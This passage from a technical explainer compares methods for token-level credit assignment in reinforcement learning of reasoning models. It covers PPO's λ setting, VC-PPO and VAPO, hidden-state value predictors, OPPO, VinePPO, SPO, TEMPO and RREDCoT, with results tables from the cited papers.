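The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the token's own TD error remains, so the advantage estimate relies on bootstrapping alone. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the later predictions cancel and leave R − V(s_t), a Monte Carlo estimate equal to the observed reward minus a baseline.

Trace D, in which the model left out a multiplication, noticed and recovered, shows the difference. Suppose the critic is exact and each step counts as one token:

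| Step in trace D | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the second "17 ×" | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| Corrects the split | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Finishes correctly | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With an exact critic, λ = 0 gives the exact advantages. A higher λ gives the same advantages on average, because the later TD errors average zero, but it adds noise. The discount factor, by contrast, changes the values themselves. With an inexact critic, a low λ makes each advantage estimate depend heavily on the critic's errors, while a high λ makes it depend on everything that happens later in the trace.

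At λ = 1, no token in a correct trace can have a negative advantage, since V is at most 1. PPO then works much like GRPO with a baseline that changes along the trace.

Most PPO software sets λ to 0.95, a value that worked well in video games and simulated robotics. At that setting, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, in a token's advantage. A wrong answer has almost no direct effect on the advantages of tokens that far back, so those advantages depend on whether the critic predicted the failure.

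### Why PPO collapsed on long traces

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with standard PPO. Its answers quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Because the reward depended only on the final answer and the KL penalty was set to zero, they looked for the cause in the advantages.

They found that one cause is how the critic is initialized. Developers commonly start it as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score finished responses. This model tends to give unfinished text a lower score, so the critic's predictions rise as the trace gets longer, regardless of content, and each rise produces a positive TD error.

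Suppose the predictions climb steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 1,000 tokens and the final answer is wrong. Each token has a TD error of about +0.0006, and with λ = 0.95 these add up to an advantage of about +0.012. The last TD error is −0.8, but its weighted effect falls below 0.012 about 80 tokens from the end, so more than 900 tokens of the failed trace get a positive advantage. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had higher advantages, and they attribute the shorter answers to this pattern.

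The other cause was the critic's training target. Standard PPO uses the same λ to build this target, so at λ = 0.95, the actual result makes up only about 0.6% of the target for a token 100 tokens from the end, and the rest comes from the critic's own predictions. If those predictions start out wrong, they get almost no direct correction in the early part of the trace.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), addresses both causes. Before reinforcement learning begins, they generate traces with a frozen policy and train the critic to predict each trace's final reward. During reinforcement learning, they keep λ = 1 for the critic, so its target is the actual reward, and use a lower λ for the policy. They reason that the critic can average out noisy targets, while noise in the advantages disrupts the policy more. The critic's remaining errors can still bias the policy's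 updates, because the policy's λ is below 1.

They trained on past AIME problems and other difficult maths questions, with a reward of +1 or −1. With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, the AIME results in per cent were:

| Training method | One answer | Best of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Pretrained critic, λ = 1 for critic and policy | 29.4 | 66.7 |
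| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 |

Doubling the context limit raised VC-PPO to 48.8% and GRPO to 38.9%. The two methods differed by less than one point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on programming problems. VC-PPO's advantage therefore appeared mainly on the kind of problem used in training.

The amount of critic pretraining also affected accuracy. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. During pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the right range of values and then learned which tokens were better than others. They suspect that it overfitted after 100 steps of pretraining.

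### Setting λ to 1 throughout

DeepSeek also found that λ mattered. An appendix to the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on the MATH benchmark, using a 16-billion-parameter model that activates 2.4 billion parameters for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1.

DeepSeek suggests another reason PPO might shorten traces. PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty at every token, so the total penalty tends to grow with length. The penalty can't explain the collapse at ByteDance, where it was zero.

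Other teams have had good results with λ = 1. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found that plain PPO trained stably with λ and γ both at 1. The Logic-RL project found that PPO with these settings clearly beat GRPO, but the project trained only on one kind of logic puzzle.

A very small training set can still make PPO with λ = 1 unstable. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PPO with λ = 1 to train on four olympiad problems, and the returns began to grow exponentially after about 100 steps. Runs with λ below 1 were stable, but they used eight easier problems, so the comparison is uncertain.

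These results are consistent if λ = 1 prevents the worst failure but leaves more noise than necessary. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, setting λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic avoided the collapse, and keeping it only for the critic raised accuracy by another 12 points.

### VAPO: a λ that depends on length

The ByteDance team extended this approach a month later. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept the pretrained critic and its λ of 1, but changed the policy's λ with the length of the trace, l:

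λ_policy = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l).

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights then have a horizon of about 5% of the trace, or 50 and 500 tokens respectively. This is meant to limit noise on short traces and to limit how much long ones rely on the critic's predictions.

Even with this formula, the last TD error reaches the first token with a weight of only about e^(−20), or two billionths, for both lengths. The first tokens therefore still depend almost entirely on the critic, which can learn their values because its targets use the full reward.

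VAPO also includes four changes unrelated to the critic's λ. It lets the probability of rare tokens rise further before clipping stops the update, gives every token in a batch equal weight, adds direct imitation of correct traces, and samples 16 traces per problem instead of one. Yue and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 32B model and removed each change in turn. The scores are average accuracies in per cent on AIME 2024, over 32 attempts per problem:

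| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO result for this base model | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the looser clipping | 46 |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct traces | 54 |
| VAPO without groups of 16 | 55 |
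| Full VAPO | 60 |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that already has the looser clipping and equal token weights. VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many training steps and reached 60.4% within 5,000 steps. Three runs peaked at 60% to 61%. The step count doesn't include the computation needed to train the critic, so VAPO's saving in computation is smaller than its saving in steps.

Removing the clipping or any one of the three changes to the critic and λ caused the largest drops. The individual drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55 over standard PPO, so the changes depend on one another. No version replaced VAPO's critic with a group average and kept everything else the same, so we can't attribute the whole 10-point lead over DAPO to the critic. But VAPO still beat DAPO with either the imitation or the groups of 16 removed, so neither alone explains the lead.

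### Marking down a bad line of reasoning early

With a critic, training can penalize a bad line of reasoning before the trace is finished. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument for value functions in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose a model starts a proof with a method that has usually failed on similar problems. If the critic's prediction drops from 0.6 to 0.2 at that choice, training can discourage the choice immediately, whereas GRPO has to wait for the final answer, which might be another 10,000 tokens away.

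The critic can do this only if it has learned from earlier traces which lines of reasoning fail and how often the model recovers from them.

Some evidence suggests that a network can make useful predictions partway through a reasoning trace. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to predict, at every token, the final result. Its input was the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally for each token. Generation stopped if the predicted chance of success fell below a threshold.

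On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 normally answered 16% correctly. When the researchers set the threshold so that the model abandoned 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the other stopping methods tested. For Qwen2.5, accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this rule never does worse than always finishing. But it can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed token, because some traces recover after a bad start. Their experiments used the predictions only to stop generation, so they don't show that training on these values would assign credit correctly.

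### Reading values from the model itself

Using the model's hidden states could also remove the need for a critic as large as the model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduced POISE, which uses linear regression to predict the model's success rate on a problem. Its inputs are the hidden states near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, plus three measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. These are already available during training, so the prediction takes very little extra compute.

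POISE generates two traces per problem and uses the hidden states of each to predict the baseline for the other. If a trace's baseline came from its own hidden states, signs of success in those states would raise the baseline and cancel part of the trace's reward. In a maths experiment, using each trace's own hidden states reduced average accuracy from 50.1% to 40.7%.

Choi and colleagues compared POISE with DAPO, PPO and RLOO, a method that uses the other trace's actual reward as the baseline. They trained on six subjects, including maths and programming, with responses of at most 8,192 tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 17 tests:

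| Method | Traces per problem | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

On average scores across the two models, POISE beat DAPO by 1.4 and 2.0 points, but led PPO by less than one point on both. PPO, whose critic predicted a value for every prefix, also beat DAPO on both averages. On the maths tests alone, PPO was 1.6 points ahead of POISE with Qwen and 1.8 points behind it with OLMo.

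Part of POISE's advantage over DAPO probably comes from covering more problems. POISE samples two traces per problem and DAPO samples eight, so POISE covers four times as many problems with the same total number of traces. RLOO covered as many problems as POISE and did about as well as DAPO, despite a much noisier baseline.

POISE predicts only one value per problem, so every token in a trace shares the same advantage. In that respect, it replaces GRPO's group average rather than PPO's token-level critic. Choi and colleagues leave token-level credit assignment to future work.

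Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for values that change during a solution. They trained a small network to predict success from the hidden states. Its predictions stayed about as accurate when they kept only fewer than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state as inputs. They call these numbers "value neurons".

Before a model had written anything, its value neurons ranked a problem it would solve above one it would fail in about 67% of pairs, averaged over four models and two tests. Guessing would give 50%, a network reading the full hidden state 60%, and question length alone 62%. By the end of a response, the value neurons' figure was mostly above 80%.

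Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its MATH500 accuracy from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing random neurons had little effect. In a test on one layer, accuracy on factual questions changed little. The researchers treat this evidence as preliminary because the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations.

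They also looked for neurons that track TD errors and named them "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that signal unexpected rewards. To measure the TD errors, they had the model finish the solution several times from the end of each paragraph. They then trained a network to predict the change in success rate from one paragraph to the next, using only changes larger than 0.3.

Xu and colleagues used this network to guide a search. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and the program kept the one with the highest predicted change. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models. The best alternative, asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct, averaged 67.3%, and choosing at random averaged 66.1%. They trained the network on problems from the same benchmark and used the best layer, so the gain might be smaller on other tasks. They did not use the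 network's predictions to train a model.

### OPPO: updating the value with each token

OPPO (oracle-prompted policy optimization) calculates a value at every token without training a critic. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, treat each token as evidence about whether the trace will succeed. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of success = old odds × P(token | success) / P(token | failure).

The program can't observe either of these probabilities, so it approximates them. For the numerator, it adds the correct answer to the prompt and measures how likely the model is to write the same token. For the denominator, it uses the token's probability under the ordinary prompt. Both measurements only rescore the existing trace, so the model doesn't have to generate new text.

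Suppose two of four attempts at 17 × 24 succeed. OPPO adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the starting value is 3/6, or 0.5. If the token "58" has a probability of 0.2 normally and 0.05 when the prompt includes the answer 408, the ratio is 0.25. Multiplying the odds of success by this ratio lowers them from 1 to 0.25. The value then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the token's advantage is the change, −0.3. A later token with the same ratio lowers the value from 0.2 to 0.06, so its advantage is only −0.14, because the trace had probably failed already.

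The ordinary probability in the denominator covers successful traces as well as failed ones, which makes the updates too small. For a ratio of 1.5 and a value of 0.5, Bayes' theorem gives a new value of 0.75, but OPPO gives 0.6. The approximation is better when failure is likely. The numerator is also imperfect, because a model that has seen the answer may favour tokens that merely resemble the answer.

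These errors are serious enough that OPPO ignores the sign of the advantages it calculates. It gives each token the sign of its trace's GRPO advantage, takes only the size from its own calculation, and then rescales across the group. A mistake in a successful trace, such as the omission in trace D, therefore has a positive sign before rescaling.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 40,000 maths problems. They tested OPPO with the model's own probabilities and with those of a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Accuracies are in per cent:

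| Method | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 12.4 |
| OPPO, own probabilities | 76.0 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 16.8 |
| OPPO, teacher's probabilities | 77.4 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 24.2 |
| OPPO, own probabilities and own signs | 71.8 | 51.0 | 43.0 | – |

When OPPO used its own signs, it did worse than GRPO on all three tests. Weighting each token by its own ratio, without the running value, reduced AIME accuracy from 49.5% to 46.8%, so most of the gain on that test came from tracking the value along the trace. The teacher version also benefits from a stronger model's knowledge, so the version that uses the model's own probabilities is a fairer comparison with GRPO.

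OPPO's lead over GRPO grew with response length. On MATH500, the lead was 0.7 points for responses of up to 256 tokens and 10.8 points for those above 1,024. An appendix reports much lower AIME 2024 scores for a model it calls Qwen3-4B, 26.7% with GRPO and 31.7% with OPPO. The appendix doesn't explain why these scores are lower, but OPPO is ahead in both sets of results.

To check the values, Li and colleagues compared them with the final results of 500 traces. The average squared error was 0.071 a quarter of the way through and 0.042 at the end. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25. But values can have a low error just by reflecting how easy each problem is, so the result doesn't show whether they distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a trace.

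### Can a critic rank individual tokens?

The evidence so far suggests that critics can detect large changes in the chance of success but can't reliably rank individual tokens. If PPO's critic were exact, λ = 0 would be the best setting for the policy, because each TD error would equal the token's advantage. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy fell at the lowest λ they tried:

| λ for the policy | Horizon | AIME accuracy (%) |
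|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 tokens | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 tokens | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 tokens | 41.9 |
| 1 | Rest of the trace | 29.4 |

The critic was useful, since settings that relied on its later predictions beat λ = 1. But it worked best when the advantages combined its predictions over 20 to 100 tokens, about the length of a sentence or short paragraph.

Most tokens matter too little for a critic to measure their effect. On a trace of 23,000 tokens, the typical exact advantage is at most 0.0033. If neighbouring predictions had independent errors of 0.05, their difference would have an error of about 0.07, more than 20 times the typical advantage. Real errors at neighbouring prefixes are probably similar and partly cancel, so the error in the difference may be smaller, but none of these studies measured how much they cancel.

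A direct test of a critic would compare its ranking of possible next steps with their measured success rates. Li and colleagues cite VinePPO, which found that PPO's critic barely beat a random baseline in this kind of test on long traces. A critic could still help training by finding the few tokens that matter most, because a slip such as "58", which lowers the chance of success by 0.675, is much easier to detect than a change of 0.003.

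## Estimating the value of a step by sampling continuations: VinePPO

VinePPO is a version of PPO that replaces the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo estimates. It estimates the value of a prefix as the share of K sampled continuations that reach the correct answer. Unlike in the combination lock, an error in one prefix's estimate can't spread to earlier prefixes.

### Nine continuations from each of two prefixes

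Suppose the model has split 17 × 24 correctly and now decides to work out 17 × 4 without writing down the steps. Before this decision, 7 of 9 continuations reach 408, but after it only 5 of 9 do. The two values are 0.78 and 0.56, so the decision gets an advantage of −0.22.

The standard errors of the two values are 0.14 and 0.17, which combine to 0.22 for the difference. The measured loss is therefore no larger than its sampling error. If the decision made no difference and both prefixes had a true value of two-thirds, the two counts would still differ by two or more about 45% of the time. A serious slip is much easier to detect. Writing "58" lowers the true value from 0.775 to 0.10, a drop of about four times the sampling error of the difference.

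As in GRPO, such errors partly cancel during training. Each value estimate is added to the credit for the step before it and subtracted from the credit for the step after it. If the estimate after the split is 0.1 too high by chance, the split gets 0.1 too much credit and the next step gets 0.1 too little.

GRPO in effect judges each step by a single continuation, which is the rest of the same trace. The variance of one right-or-wrong result is at most 0.25, and averaging nine results lowers that maximum to 0.028. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Segment Policy Optimization* that four or nine continuations per prefix were enough for effective training.

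### Testing PPO's critic against sampled values

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) trained two small maths models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH. The method divides each solution into steps, for example at line breaks, and samples continuations from the step boundaries.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested PPO's critics, which often estimated the expected reward poorly and barely beat a random baseline at comparing alternative next steps. The researchers suggest that these weaknesses may explain why methods without a critic do so well.

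VinePPO outperformed PPO and the other methods tested on both benchmarks. It needed as little as a third of the time PPO did, even though it had to generate extra text for every update. At the same training accuracy, it was also more accurate on the test problems, which suggests that it learned more general skills from each sample.

The test applies only to the critics in those runs, and VC-PPO's gains on AIME suggest that a pretrained critic can be more useful.

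### The cost on long traces

The amount of extra text is roughly the number of branch points, times K, times the average length remaining. If the branch points are evenly spaced, the average continuation is half as long as the trace. With K = 9, the cost of valuing one trace is:

| Trace length | Branch points | Extra tokens | Multiple of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 (every 50 tokens) | 22,500 | 45 |
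| 500 | 500 (every token) | 1.1 million | 2,250 |
| 23,000 | 10 (every 2,300 tokens) | 1.0 million | 45 |
| 23,000 | 460 (every 50 tokens) | 48 million | 2,070 |
| 23,000 | 23,000 (every token) | 2.4 billion | 103,500 |

If the distance between branch points is fixed, doubling the length of the trace quadruples the compute required. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their experiments on long traces because they considered it impractical at that length.

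In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) measured the compute this sampling takes on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. With at most 40 segments per trace, estimating the values took 100 GPU-hours, or more than three per problem. Cutting the continuations short would save time, but the team found that it discarded many of them, including correct ones, which makes the values too low.

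In one example, the standard deviation of the value estimates fell below 0.1 after about five samples. If the model had a 50% chance of success from a prefix, the standard deviation after five samples would be 0.22. So the model's chance of success was probably close to 0 or 1 at most prefixes in that example, and a few samples are enough to estimate such values.

### Branching at uncertain tokens

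Besides the extra compute, another reason to avoid branching at every token is that most tokens can barely change the value. If the policy gives a token probability p, the token's advantage is (1 − p) times the difference between its action value and the average action value of the alternatives. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore has an advantage between −0.01 and 0.01, which is far too small to detect with nine continuations.

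Guo and colleagues' method, SPO, looks for tokens with a probability below a set threshold, which they call cutpoints. In their main experiment on short solutions, each segment contained five cutpoints, and the program sampled nine continuations at each boundary. They also applied each segment's advantage only to its cutpoints. With RhoMath 1.1B, accuracy on GSM8K was:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
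| GRPO | 45.7 |
| GRPO, updating only low-probability tokens | 53.6 |
| SPO, updating all tokens | 55.0 |
| SPO, updating only low-probability tokens | 56.7 |

SPO was more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text. But ignoring the predictable tokens raised GRPO's accuracy by 7.9 points without any new value estimates. When both methods ignored those tokens, the sampled values added only 3.1 points.

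Shortening segments from five cutpoints to two improved results only slightly, while lengthening them to a hundred made results much worse. Dividing solutions at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens also worked less well than dividing them at cutpoints.

### Reusing the samples in a tree

VinePPO discards the continuations it uses to estimate values. For long traces, Guo and colleagues instead arrange the samples in a tree and train on them. The model writes six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, giving 216 complete traces. The value of a segment is the average result of the traces that pass through it, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of its siblings. If all segments have the same length, the tree contains as much text as 86 separate traces.

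They used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, first with a context limit of about 2,000 tokens and then with about 4,000. The accuracies on MATH500, in per cent, depended strongly on how much text the model could write in the test:

| Context limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

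With the longest limit, SPO's lead over GRPO shrank from 11.6 points to 0.8, and the two methods tied on AIME 2024. The model therefore seems to have learned from the tree mainly to reach answers in fewer tokens. Each trace also had only three segments, so the method still couldn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a segment.

TEMPO, the tree method by Tran and colleagues, avoids extra sampling altogether by using the prefixes that ordinary GRPO traces happen to share. It adds the change in the tree's value to the usual GRPO signal:

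A_(i,t) = [r_i − mean reward + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)] / standard deviation.

In the earlier group of four traces, A and C share the correct split, and B and D share the wrong one. One trace in each pair succeeds, so the value is 0.5 before and after either split. In trace A, writing "68" raises the value from 0.5 to 1 and gets an advantage of +2, while its other tokens get +1. In trace C, "58" gets −2. In trace D, the correction gets +2, but the omission still gets +1.

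These values are much noisier than VinePPO's, because only a few traces, and often just one, follow each branch. TEMPO still raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on MATH to 91.0%, compared with 87.6% for GRPO and 87.4% for PPO. It reached GRPO's best accuracy about 1.4 times as fast. With the smaller 1.7B model, its lead over GRPO was 4.6 points in the main comparison but only 0.5 to 2 points in a test of different group sizes.

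### Sharing credit with Shapley values

The change in value after a step depends on which steps came before it. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, reduce this dependence by averaging a step's contribution over different orders. Suppose a solution has two steps, and the chance of success is 0.2 without either, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.8 with both:

| Order | Credit for first step | Credit for second step |
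|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reversed | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The credits in each row add up to 0.6, the total rise in the chance of success. The exact calculation requires a value for every combination of steps. There are 1,024 combinations for 10 steps and about a trillion for 40, so practical methods use only a sample.

*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to reasoning by rearranging the steps of a solution into alternative chains. The method also uses steps with zero credit to shorten the reasoning. Across seven benchmarks, it outperformed GRPO, DAPO, VinePPO and SPO. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and cuts in token use of up to 18.1%.

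Reordering is harder to justify for the steps of a calculation than for independent players on a team. The line "340 + 68 = 408" depends on the two products before it, so moving it to the start can change the chance of success just because the text no longer makes sense.

### Redistributing the reward over segments

RREDCoT also saves compute, by estimating each segment's contribution without generating any continuations. It adapts RUDDER, a method that Jose Arjona-Medina, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2019 for tasks with delayed rewards. RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final return from an unfinished attempt, then gives each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction.

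The new rewards add up to the original return, so the best policy stays the same. In an ideal redistribution, each step has already received its full credit, so the expected future reward after every step is zero and there is no reward left for Bellman backups to pass back.

RREDCoT replaces the recurrent network with the language model itself. After each segment, it measures the probability the model would assign to the correct answer if it had to answer immediately. It also measures the probability of a reference solution, as a proxy for the value of continuing to reason. The segment's share of the reward depends on how much these two probabilities change.

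To choose the segments, the program first splits the trace at markers such as line breaks. It then merges the neighbouring pieces with the least uncertainty about the next token until the desired number of segments remains.

Ielanskyi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps with responses of up to 25,000 tokens, far longer than in the VinePPO or TEMPO experiments. The results in per cent were:

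| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |

RREDCoT also led by about two points on MATH500 and Minerva Math. The differences on the AIME tests were between half a problem and two problems. RREDCoT used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as training without redistribution, as well as reference solutions that GRPO didn't use. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of better credit assignment.

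RREDCoT may also give a good step too little credit when the model finds a valid approach that differs from the reference solution, because the reference then becomes less likely. The researchers consider this rare in maths but acknowledge that the estimates can become meaningless when a problem has several very different solutions.

### When a step's credit is well defined

Even with perfect sampling, the wrong split in the multiplication example can have at least four correct credits, just as the slip "58" had two:

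| Alternative to the wrong split | Who continues the trace | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice of a policy that picks each split half the time | Current policy | −0.3 |
| Correct split | Current policy | −0.6 |
| Correct split | Current policy, best of 16 attempts | −0.03 |
| Correct split | Best possible continuation | 0 |

Zhang recommends that researchers specify the alternative, the continuation method, the length limit, the answer checker and the source of randomness. If the two branches start from the same restored state and share these settings, the average difference between their results is an unbiased estimate of the credit defined this way.

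Restarting from text may not meet the first condition. While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token. VinePPO restarts by feeding the text back in as a new prompt, so the software recomputes those results. Tiny rounding differences can then change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect with three models, estimating the credit of the same tokens twice by resuming from the saved state and once by feeding the text back in. The two resumed runs disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates. Feeding the text back in changed the estimates 14 to 28 percentage points more often than that.

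These tests focused on tokens where the model's top choices were nearly tied, and Matteson warns mainly against measuring credit from a single sample. Averaging nine continuations should reduce the random disagreement, but it can't remove any consistent difference between the original state and the recomputed one. He recommends resuming from the saved state or using software whose calculations don't depend on what else is processed at the same time.

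Hidden information causes a deeper problem for agents that use tools. Suppose an unrecorded setting determines which of two servers an agent picks, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The same records fit two cases. In the first, server A always works and server B works only under the setting that leads the agent to pick B, so choosing A over B raises the chance of success by 0.5. In the second, the servers' roles are reversed, and choosing A over B lowers it by 0.5. Zhang uses a proof of this form to show that text, actions and rewards alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed.

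A maths solution has no outside server, so this problem is much less serious there. But Zhang's distinction between a measured effect and a prediction still applies. A critic's value and a score based on the model's own probabilities are both predictions until someone compares them with sampled continuations. Ielanskyi and colleagues made this comparison for RREDCoT and found that its credits correlated fairly well with sampled values, especially towards the end of a trace.
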